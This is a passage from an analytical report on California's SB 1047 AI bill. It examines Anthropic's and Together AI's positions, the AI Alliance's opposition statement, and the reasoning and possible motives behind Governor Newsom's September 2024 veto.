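Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Anthropic liked the requirement to publish safety plans and be honest about them. It had doubts about the auditing rules and court orders issued before any harm had occurred, and it said legislators had not addressed its concerns about making cloud companies check their customers' identities. Amodei also thought supporters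 had been slow to take the bill's side effects seriously.

Anthropic judged carefully and had a good view of the risks, but it sells closed models, and Amodei did not discuss open weights in the letter. He found the burden manageable "for companies like ours", which does not establish whether it would have been manageable for a developer that publishes its weights.

### Where Together AI fits

Together AI's commercial interests were close to those of the open-source startups, but its documented connection to the opposition is through the AI Alliance.

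In the September statement the Alliance wrote "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns", but it signed only in its own name and did not list the members who agreed. Its founding members and collaborators included NASA, the National Science Foundation, Yale and the University of California, Berkeley, and NASA probably had not taken a position on a California bill. Together AI is more likely to have agreed, since it sells access to open models, but the statement does not establish that it did.

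Some members had their own views. Hugging Face belonged to the Alliance, but in August it joined Mozilla in asking for changes to the bill. The first three people to sign the veto letter were Berkeley professors, while their colleague Stuart Russell was among the experts the sponsors offered to journalists after the veto.

A named signature is better evidence of someone's view than a statement from an association they belong to. Y Combinator's founders each chose to sign, although the company gathered the signatures in less than 48 hours and some founders may not have studied the bill closely. An association's statement mainly shows what its leaders wanted and what they expected members to tolerate. IBM and Meta led the Alliance, and Meta was campaigning against the bill separately.

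### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and to keep up as they change.

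Newsom rejected some of the opposition's arguments, including the claim that there was no problem to solve, and said California should not wait for a catastrophe. He also wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, although OpenAI and several members of Congress had wanted the state to leave the matter to the federal government.

Newsom did not mention open source, open weights or startups in his veto message. His closest reference was a warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which could apply equally to open and closed models. His complaint about high-risk uses resembles Ng's argument, but his complaint about small models conflicted with what the open-source groups wanted. They had asked for more protection for small developers, and a law designed to meet Newsom's objection might have covered many of the smaller models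 that Together AI's customers use.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The veto message may also not fully explain Newsom's thinking. Twelve days earlier, he had spoken of a possible "chilling effect" on AI development and said of California's lead, "I don't want to lose that", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). That concern was about the state's economy as a whole. He also told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of bills like this one could depend on who had been "the last person on the call".

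Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have seen a veto as the safer choice after so many people in the industry called the bill dangerous. The open-source groups could have contributed to the veto this way, even if Newsom never accepted their particular argument.
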